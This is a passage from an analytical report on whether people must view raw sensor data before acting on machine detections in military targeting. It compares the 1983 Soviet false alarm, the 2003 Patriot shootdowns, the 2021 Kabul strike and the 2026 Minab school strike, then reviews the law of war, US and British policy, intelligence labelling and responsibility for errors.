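Even when a system offers the picture with every report, analysts may leave most pictures unopened. An analyst who receives 200 detections an hour and needs 30 seconds to examine each image chip would need 100 minutes to examine them all. They can examine at most 120 an hour, and fewer if they have other work. The experience of the students with two extra jobs suggests that fewer reports or more analysts would help, but a clearer button for opening the image would not help much.

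Which chips analysts leave unopened matters as much as how many. People check least when they believe the machine is reliable, so a busy analyst will probably accept high-scoring detections without opening their chips and check the doubtful ones. That is a sensible way to save time if the scores are accurate, but with software as overconfident as the Air Force's experimental missile detector, the analyst would skip the reports that most needed checking.

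Armed forces often cite speed as the reason for not looking at the raw output, but the strength of that argument depends on the task. In the war with Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to give senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short period. Yet looking at each of 1,000 proposed targets for 30 seconds takes a little over eight hours of analysts' time, or 25 minutes for a team of 20. Analysts have time for a look that short even when the target can move within 20 minutes, and it would let them spot a bus that the software had labeled a launcher.

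A 30-second check would not catch a good decoy. To tell one from a real launcher, an analyst may have to compare older images or wait for another sensor. At ten minutes each, the same 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or more than eight hours from each person on the team. If commanders allow only 30 seconds, the analyst's approval means only that the picture resembles a launcher, which the software had already reported.

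## Four incidents compared: what people saw and what the data showed

Most people in those experiments were students or survey volunteers, and their mistakes hurt nobody. In four incidents between 1983 and 2026, lives depended on how people acted on a computer's alert, a live video or a database entry. Only the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved a computer that analysed the data next to the sensor. The other three incidents are included only for comparison.

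### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow. The centre received data from satellites that used infrared telescopes to detect the hot exhaust of American missiles. A computer on the ground classified the signals. That night it reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the display rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

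The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds, but Petrov did not know that at the time. He had a few minutes to decide and reported a false alarm, though he later said he had never been sure. A program was supposed to filter out such reflections, and engineers later rewrote it, according to David Hoffman's 1999 Washington Post article about Petrov.

Accounts differ on whether anyone checked a picture. Petrov told the BBC that a group of satellite radar operators said they had registered no missiles, but that they were only a support service and the rules required him to go by the computer. Some other retellings describe visual observers who watched the telescope's picture in a darkened room and saw no rocket flame.

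Hoffman adds that the Soviet ground radars showed no attack. But these radars could not detect missiles below the horizon, so they would have picked up a real attack only some minutes after the satellites did. Until then, Petrov could not use the lack of radar detections to tell an attack from a false alarm.

His other reasons had little to do with sensor data. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had been rushed into service. He also cited a gut feeling, and the software used none of these reasons. If the visual observers existed, a person looking at the picture also got the right answer, but the evidence for them is thin. There seems to be no published Soviet inquiry, and the main witness gave his accounts many years later.

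The usual story that one man prevented a nuclear war is also uncertain. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. A government would want people to believe this, but it may well be true. If so, the fact that the radars later detected no missiles would have mattered a great deal.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

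Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks each object, and a computer in a nearby vehicle classifies the object, partly from its speed and path. The crew see a symbol on a screen. This is edge processing, although it is used for shooting rather than gathering intelligence. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles brought down two allied aircraft and killed the three airmen aboard.

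The first incident involved a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

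The crew checked by sending a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but no answer came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed without its pilots knowing. A wider picture of the air traffic might have helped, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules for self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

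On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge ordered only that the launchers be made ready. By his account, the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready, without anyone separately deciding to shoot.

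The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in January 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach might suit a mass missile attack, but the batteries in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles over several weeks, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

An error that is rare across all flights can still account for a large share of engagements, as in the launcher example. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But if they engaged only those two aircraft and the nine missiles, 18 per cent of their targets were friendly.

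Seeing the raw sensor output would probably not have saved either aircraft. A Patriot radar does not produce a picture in which a person could recognise a Tornado, and its unprocessed returns are even harder to interpret than the symbol on the display. The Patriot operators needed more time, a working identification signal or a report from another source. For this kind of sensor, a rule that somebody must look at the raw output would do little to protect pilots.

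### The Kabul drone strike of 2021

In Kabul, people had live video and plenty of time to study it. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at the city's airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, US forces looking for a second attacker used Reaper drones to follow a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. They watched the driver and other men load containers into the car and concluded that the containers held explosives.

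The containers held water. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Officials first cited a second explosion as evidence that the car had carried a bomb, but the military later decided that a gas tank was a more likely cause.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings in November 2021. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). Once the team had linked the Corolla to the expected attack, ordinary errands looked like preparations. Said also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but he stressed that the child was not obvious and that a viewer would have had to be looking for one.

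No on-sensor software had filtered what the team saw, so the case is evidence that giving people the video is not enough. A second viewer whose only job was to search for civilians might have noticed the child in time, and Said recommended having a separate team challenge the main one's conclusions. Software that marked every person in the frame might also have helped. But studying the video more closely would not have settled what was in the containers, because water and explosives look the same from a drone when they are in containers. The New York Times answered that question with security-camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace, which showed him filling containers with water.

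The Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details of the operation in less than a month, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The recorded video made Said's finding about the child possible. If the drone had sent only "car, 1; adults, 3" and deleted the rest, nobody could have reviewed the video afterward.

### The Minab school strike of 2026

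On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes a preliminary US military inquiry that found American forces likely responsible. Fragments at the site were consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was known to be using in the war. President Trump said in June that he did not think the strike was American.

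The Pentagon had not released the inquiry's findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Nearly everything public about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously, and the full report may contradict some of it.

Counts of the dead also vary. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths, names at least 157 people, 123 of them children, but also gives a stricter minimum of 152. Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths the next day and soon raised this to 168. In April the local prosecutor reduced it to 156, including 120 pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the toll at over 170. The highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers, appears in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which attributes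 it to Iranian state media. Other outlets give 168 as the total, so the 14 teachers may have been counted twice.

#### What the images showed and what the database said

The school building had once belonged to the base. Just Security dates its separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The yard also gained painted markings for a sports pitch, and the walls got blue and pink decoration. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and finds an outdoor play area on Google Earth by 2017. The school had also had a website for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

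The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the US military's target database, still coded the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used that coding to produce strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that one analyst had noticed the change, according to Шафирко (2026), *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, a summary for a Russian state outlet dated 27 June. A fuller summary, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, credits the same findings to the Los Angeles Times. In 2019, the analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. Separately, an official told the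 Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school and that the people who developed targets did not know.

The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, The Decoder reports, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Democratic senator Kaine (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter why the Pentagon kept revalidating the school as a target after an analyst had raised concerns. Each review that rereads the old entry can repeat its mistake, so repeated confirmations added very little assurance, as with the three drones and the tanker.

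Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the entrances, walls and play area were already there. Someone who looked at it with an open mind could have seen a school, or at least a reason to ask questions. Either nobody looked closely, or the word "military" in the entry influenced what they saw, much as expecting an attack had influenced what people saw in Kabul.

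#### What reviewers did before the strike

The target did not need a quick decision. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance from a list built up over decades. Reviewers would have rechecked such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, common practice was to have image-comparison software search for changes. Nobody has established that anyone requested such a search. Albergotti's sources thought reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

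Later reporting makes that excuse harder to accept. CNN's sources said in July that the target-development software contained alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence, The New Arab reports. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to CNN's account on KEYT's website. An optional procedure called target vetting also tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether anyone started it.

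According to O'Connor, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an analyst needed half an hour per target to compare a recent image with an older one and search for the address online, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 25 hours each for a team of 20. That would be too slow for a launcher about to drive away, but the school stayed in the same place, and almost seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike.

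The Pentagon had also cut about 90 per cent of the staff working to reduce civilian harm, according to Kalinin (2026), *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's September report on the inquiry. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the Minab site. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that cuts there stopped work on updating the no-strike lists, which staff already knew were out of date.

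#### Whether Maven was to blame

Palantir's Maven Smart System shows data from more than 150 sources on one screen and helps staff choose and plan strikes. In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the inquiry who said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software had caused the strike. Kalinin summarizes both positions.

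Many officials blamed people for the failure. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since software could have compared the satellite images or found the school with an internet search. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

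The sources disagree on how the school got onto the list. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, it had been "added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". Albergotti describes a list that people had compiled over many years. Both could be true if Maven drew on the old list and ranked its entries, though nothing published so far shows that it did. Just Security raises this possibility and warns that such software could have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

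The claim that people failed and the claim about what staff expected of Maven are easier to reconcile than the public argument suggests. Users who believe a program is doing the checking may check less carefully themselves, even if the program makes no errors. That would be automation bias, and it is easy to fall into when the screen looks the same whether the software has checked a target's age and found no problem or has not checked it at all. However, Bloomberg's sources did not say that anyone skipped a check for this reason, and CNN's account suggests a worse problem, which is that commanders may have set warnings aside. If they did, better software would have given them another warning to ignore.

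No sensor processed its own data in this case, and the images were available in archives and on the public internet. But the database entry served the same purpose as a detection record, and nothing prompted the officers who used it to open an image. The entry was worse than a detection record in one respect, because it didn't include the date of the observation. If it had read "military, last seen 2012", the officers would have had a reason to ask whether the site was still military.

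The military has been slow to find out more. Analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of all the intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. One source defended the delay by saying that this review could not run alongside the independent inquiry, which had sent its findings to Central Command in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to hold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay more in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than in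 whether a person or a machine decides.

### Comparing the four cases

| Incident | What the sensors recorded | What software or a database concluded | What people viewed | Would a closer look have helped? | On-sensor processing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Five missile launches | A computer alert, and possibly the telescope's picture | It may have helped Petrov, but accounts differ | No, a ground computer |
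| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Radar tracks of two allied aircraft | An anti-radiation missile and a ballistic missile | Symbols on a screen | Raw radar returns probably not, but waiting would probably have saved the Tornado | Yes, beside the radar |
| Kabul strike, 2021 | A car, containers and, near the end, a child | Nothing that replaced the video | Live video for about eight hours | Yes for the child, no for the contents of the containers | No |
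| Minab strike, 2026 | A school walled off from a base | Part of a military base | A database entry and, reportedly, old imagery | Yes, and one analyst had noticed in 2019 | No |

These cases make it hard to defend a simple rule that a person must see the picture. In the Kabul case, people watched it for hours and were wrong, while Petrov was right mainly for reasons that did not come from a picture. The cases do support a narrower rule, that someone should look with a particular doubt in mind and that others should act on what that person finds. The analyst in 2019 looked in this way, but the information system kept others from acting on the finding.

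The four incidents don't show how often on-sensor processing goes wrong. They are famous because people died or nearly did, and nobody records the days when an analyst opened an image chip and deleted a false report, or when the software was right and the analyst was wrong. Only the Patriot record includes a rough count of the times when nothing happened. Patriot crews had a minute to defend themselves, so even that count is a poor guide to a task like counting ships from a satellite.

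None of the four incidents tests Hart's worst case either, in which the sensor deletes the original data and sends a wrong report that nobody can check. Such an incident might never appear in a list like this one. Reporters could show that the Minab site was a school because satellite images from 2013 onwards still existed. If the only record had been a sensor's label of "military", they would have had no images to compare.

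## Legal duties and responsibility when nobody has viewed the data

None of the main published rules explicitly requires a person to view raw sensor output. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, US weapons policy calls for human judgement, and US intelligence standards require analysts to describe their sources. A commander who attacked a building because a sensor had labelled it "military" would not break these rules simply by failing to look at an image. Under some of them, however, it would be hard to excuse an officer who had the image and the time to look at it but didn't.

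### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, comes closest to requiring a person to view the data. It obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The duty applies to attacks, so it does not cover a satellite that counts ships for a weekly report until someone uses the report to choose a target.

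More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and neither Israel nor Iran is a party, so the treaty itself bound none of the states at war when missiles hit the school in Minab. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds every state. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, commanders are to presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates a military objective.

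Much depends on the word "feasible". When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. It added that commanders have to base their decisions on the "information from all sources which is reasonably available to them". If a drone reports a launcher and still holds an image chip that its operator could request in ten seconds, requesting it is plainly feasible. A commander who attacked without it would need a good reason, such as the launcher being about to fire. If the drone has already deleted the image, the commander can only hold fire or look for another source.

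So a sensor that deletes its images reduces what the law can require of the commander. Article 57 applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack, and they rarely chose what the sensor would keep. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal took a wider view of the duty. It said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence and direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets. On that reading, a force that threw away images it could easily have kept might be at fault even if the last officer in the chain did everything possible. The committee's opinion binds no court, and no court seems to have applied it to on-sensor processing.

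The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol accepts that commanders cannot have personal knowledge of every target. It adds that even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information and, if necessary, order more reconnaissance, partly because enemies build fake targets. The content of a report therefore matters legally. An analyst who sees goalposts painted beside a supposed barracks has a specific doubt and a duty to act on it. A commander who reads only "barracks, 94 per cent" knows that the software is sometimes wrong, but has no specific reason to doubt this report more than any other.

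After a mistaken strike, the legal question is usually whether people acted reasonably on what they knew. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, described an investigation of the Minab strike in those terms to ABC 17 News. That standard protects commanders who were deceived despite taking care, but it could also protect commanders who knew little because their own side had bought a sensor that provided little information.

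### What US weapons policy covers

Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though American officials often say it does. He helped to lead the latest revision of the policy while at the Pentagon. The policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012 and was last publicly updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

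Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. US diplomats have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets leaves less time for judgement than a drone searching for a vehicle. That is a fair reason for having more than one standard, but it gives the designer of either weapon no guidance on what the operator needs to see.

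The directive does not apply to many sensors, such as those on surveillance satellites, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. An armed Reaper is a harder case. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it identifies possible targets and cues an operator, as long as the operator still selects the target. The same recognition program could fall under the directive on an armed drone and outside it on a satellite, although a false report of a launcher from either could lead to the same strike.

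Where the directive does apply, the Department of Defense requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic testing. It also wants controls that trained operators can readily understand. A screen that shows a clear symbol but no picture could satisfy all of this.

The policy is also under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text seems to have become public by early December. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

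The White House wants AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as letting people monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. If a sensor discards every image in which it detects nothing, nobody can monitor what it misses, so a lawyer could argue that it fails this test. But the memorandum doesn't say how much monitoring is enough, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. It also states that commanders remain "responsible and accountable," but the obligations it refers to concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy, not the accuracy of reports about foreign targets.

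The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software covering the process from finding a target to striking it should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions instead.

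Either approach could bring more intelligence software under the directive, which would help with testing, but neither would settle whether "appropriate" judgement requires seeing a picture. The House text was only a committee bill, which binds nobody until Congress passes it.

### Targeting doctrine and a British comparison

Joint targeting doctrine, the US military's common guidance on choosing and attacking targets, is even harder to check because the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing or releasing it. Bloomberg described the text in June, and *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, relays that description. The revision reportedly mentions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

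Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine has already moved people from starting strikes to monitoring them. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of the same reporting, says the doctrine describes a possible transition and stresses that humans initiate actions under present rules. Neither outlet is a strong source for an unpublished American document, but Sputnik's more cautious version is more likely to be right because Wondrasek's own quotation contrasts systems that people monitor with "today's" human-in-the-loop ones.

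Both versions of the doctrine concern who starts an action, and neither account mentions a rule on what that person must see. Similarly, the 2009 version of a public Joint Staff instruction on estimating harm to civilians requires "reasonable certainty" that an object is a lawful target but does not specify how to reach that certainty.

British policy requires slightly more. The November 2024 version of the United Kingdom's *Joint Service Publication 936* calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of the allies' wording on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website. That phrase is no more precise than the American one, but the wider British policy, published in 2022, adds a principle of understanding. The people concerned must understand an AI system and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers must build in ways for them to do so.

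That principle gives a British officer better grounds for asking what a report of "truck, 94 per cent" is based on. But a project team could try to meet it with a training course on the detector's error rates, and the officer might still never see the raw data. The United Kingdom is also bound by Article 57, so a British commander has a treaty duty to verify targets as well as a policy to follow.

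### Intelligence standards and the machine-generated label

US intelligence agencies' rules about evidence are more specific than the weapons policy. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its present form in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including the age of the information and the possibility of deception. They must also explain their uncertainty and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions. A companion, Directive 206, requires references that let readers trace the sources.

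A detection record does not fit these standards well. Directive 203 distinguishes how likely something is from how much confidence an analyst has in the judgement, and bars analysts from combining the two in one sentence. A reader could take the "94 per cent" beside a truck for either, though a score that nobody has checked may not measure likelihood or confidence. A reference to the source is also less useful if the sensor has deleted the image.

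When software has done the exploitation, an agency would have a weak argument that a detection record is only processed data and that the standards start to apply when a person writes about it. The drafters did have analysts' written products in mind, but deciding that a patch of pixels is a launcher is the kind of judgement the standards cover when a person makes it.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has acknowledged the problem most clearly. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency had begun putting a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", on intelligence products made by AI. GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which comes mainly from images and maps. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that he called these products "100 percent machine-generated" and said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know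 this so that they could ask more questions.

According to Whitworth, the label contains a matrix showing whether a machine did the exploitation of the image or only the dissemination. Software fills in the label from information about each product. An analyst may have studied the image if a machine only sent out the product, but perhaps nobody looked at it if a machine also did the exploitation. Whitworth's remark that "no human hands" took part referred to "that particular template and that particular dissemination", so it does not show that every labelled product lacked human analysis.

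A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release the label's full text. Whitworth did not mention error rates, a link to the original image or the conditions in which the agency had tested the software, though the label may include some of these. Without them, a commander would know that nobody had checked the product but would be no better able to judge whether it was wrong.

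Whitworth also named three kinds of work in which a person may need to double-check the software: targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. These are sensible choices, because a false target can get people killed, a false warning can start a crisis, and a rock missing from a chart can sink a ship. But he said only that a check "may" be needed and did not describe a fixed rule. Whether a product falls into one of these categories also depends on how someone later uses it. A routine count of vehicles at a depot becomes targeting material when a planner picks one of the vehicles as a target, and by then the image may no longer exist.

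Whitworth has since left the agency, and nothing public seems to show whether his successor has changed the label. The rules behind the label have changed. A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 barred agencies from circulating intelligence based solely on AI output without a sufficiently clear warning to readers. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum that called for the framework, along with "associated guidance", and so appears to have removed the ban. It also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by early September. One of these may keep the requirement to warn readers, but outsiders cannot currently point to a published rule that requires a warning.

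### Answering for evidence nobody could inspect

Hart asked whether the Air Force could hold a junior analyst negligent for passing on a machine's false report. Many moral philosophers hold that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. If the software reports a bus as "truck, 94 per cent", an analyst with no image and no history of the software's errors hardly meets either condition. They could refuse to pass on the report, but they have no more reason to refuse it than any other.

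The result is often the same under criminal law. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake about a target is usually not a crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. But a program does not commit a crime when it mistakes a bus for a truck, so its false record could lead to many deaths without the commander or anyone else being criminally liable.

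The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a responsibility gap in 2004. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, where an organisation blames the person closest to the machine. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Commanders have long acted on reports they could not check themselves. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign advised against holding the aircrew responsible, and thought senior leaders should not be charged when another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA still held some of its own staff responsible, dismissing one officer and reprimanding six others, and the United States paid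 compensation to China and the victims' families.

The Belgrade case shows that responsibility can survive a long chain of reports, but tracing it depended on evidence that on-sensor processing can remove. Investigators could question the people involved and examine what those people had used, so they were able to trace the error to an unsuitable method of working out the building's position from its street address. If a sensor's software makes the mistake and deletes the image, investigators may establish that the report was false without ever learning why. An analyst can also tell a commander before a strike whether anyone saw the launcher's tubes or only its outline, whereas a detection record contains that information only if its designers included a field for it.

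People rely on instruments that show a reading but not how it was produced. A pilot who relies on an altimeter to land in fog is not reckless, because engineers have tested altimeters and can answer for the results. By the same reasoning, responsibility for a detector's mistakes could rest mainly with the people who tested it, bought it and approved where to use it.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) summarises an ethical framework by Taddeo that keeps moral responsibility with people. The framework traces unwanted results through the network of those who develop and deploy a system, so that they have a reason to improve it.

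This is probably the best answer to Hart's question about the junior analyst. If a detector passed its tests in the desert and an official sent it to a forest, the official is to blame for the extra misses, but assigning that blame requires a record of the test conditions and of the decision to go beyond them. Unlike an altimeter, a detector can also face conditions that an enemy created and no test covered, such as stripes painted on trucks. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and fielding, but an unarmed sensor gets no such review. It goes through ordinary acquisition testing, which may never establish who will rely on its reports or what images they will have.

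Article 36 of Additional Protocol I might fill part of the gap, because it requires the states bound by the protocol to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. It is debatable whether that includes software that only proposes targets, and a state reviewing software before buying it could not foresee every later use.

### Replacing sight with symbols

In *Transcending the fog of war?*, Huelss (2024) argues that a commander might escape blame and still understand less about a war fought through symbols on a map. He is writing about the US military's plan to link the sensors and commanders of all its services. He calls the change "de-visualisation", meaning that human sight, direct or through a camera, plays a smaller part in war. The term also covers what algorithms leave out when they select, and new forms of camouflage meant to disrupt machine vision.

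Huelss starts from an older American model of decision-making, the OODA loop, in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. The newer plan compresses these into three steps: sense, make sense and act. In the older model, people based their knowledge on what they saw and acted on that knowledge. If software does the sensing and most of the sense-making, he argues, people lose a basis for their control over force, even if they keep the authority to approve or reject it. He describes the result as a deliberate surrender of control for efficiency that the military expects to gain.

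A person who sees a compound on video notices things nobody asked about, such as washing on a line or a child's bicycle, that might change their mind about what the place is. A sensor report of "building, occupied" would be accurate but omit these details. A commander who receives such reports for months may know precisely how many buildings are in a district but have little sense of who lives there.

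But Huelss relies largely on strategy documents and official statements, which show what the military wants rather than what its officers no longer notice. His own account also makes it harder to argue that people once saw clearly and are now losing that ability. He points out that drone video narrows a viewer's attention as well as extending it, that it is often low-resolution, and that the cameras record more than people can watch. The analysts in Kabul saw what they expected to see even though they had hours of video.

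The loss Huelss describes also occurs mainly with images and video, where an untrained person might recognise something the software has no category for. Radar returns and radio signals already needed a machine to interpret them.

### When approval carries no judgement

A commander who chooses among targeting options prepared by software could be in charge of the decision and still not know what the software left out. Officials usually offer the reassurance that a person still decides. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI tools that scan intelligence feeds and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". According to a press release quoted by Defense One (2026), the tools do not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The same release says that the software translates its findings into "clearly presented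 options".

Approval can become a formality when operators lack time, as well as when they lack evidence. Wondrasek repeats reports that Israeli operators approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in about 20 seconds each. The Israeli military disputes such accounts and says its analysts examine targets independently. According to Katrina Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before its developers added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She thinks the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding as the process speeds up.

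The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers. One person approving 5,000 targets in 24 hours would have 17 seconds for each, while 20 people on duty around the clock would have nearly six minutes. The actual pace of strikes is slower. Task & Purpose cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that US forces struck 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. At that pace, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would have had almost an hour per target, so a shortage of time at this scale is partly the result of how many reviewers the military chooses to employ.

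In their white paper on visual reconnaissance, Anneken and colleagues say they think careful design can keep human approval meaningful. They conclude that the human should remain the final and sole decision-maker, with software that explains its results. Three of the seven authors work for HENSOLDT, a German maker of military sensors, and the other four work for Fraunhofer IOSB, a German applied-research institute. HENSOLDT has an obvious interest in the conclusion that such systems can be ethical. The paper's examples are still useful because they show what a meaningful decision, as the authors understand it, requires.

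In one example, software on a submarine examines the periscope view and cannot tell whether a boat is military or civilian, so the screen displays a warning that the operator's help is needed. Coloured overlays then show that a harpoon on the boat raised the military score, and the operator can recognise it as a fishing boat. In another example, the system guarding a camp with two security perimeters detects a fast vehicle and a group of people inside the outer perimeter. It opens live footage of both for the officer on duty.

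Both operators can correct the software because they can see the picture. Without it, the submarine's operator would see two uncertain scores and could not discover that the problem was a harpoon. The white paper's case for human decision-making therefore does not apply to a sensor that sends only detection records. Its third example is more troubling because the software contributes to the legal judgement as well as the identification. A chat-style assistant helps to find an "eligible target" in an inhabited area while implicitly taking account of the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. An officer who approved its answer without seeing either the image or the reasoning would be giving little more than formal approval.

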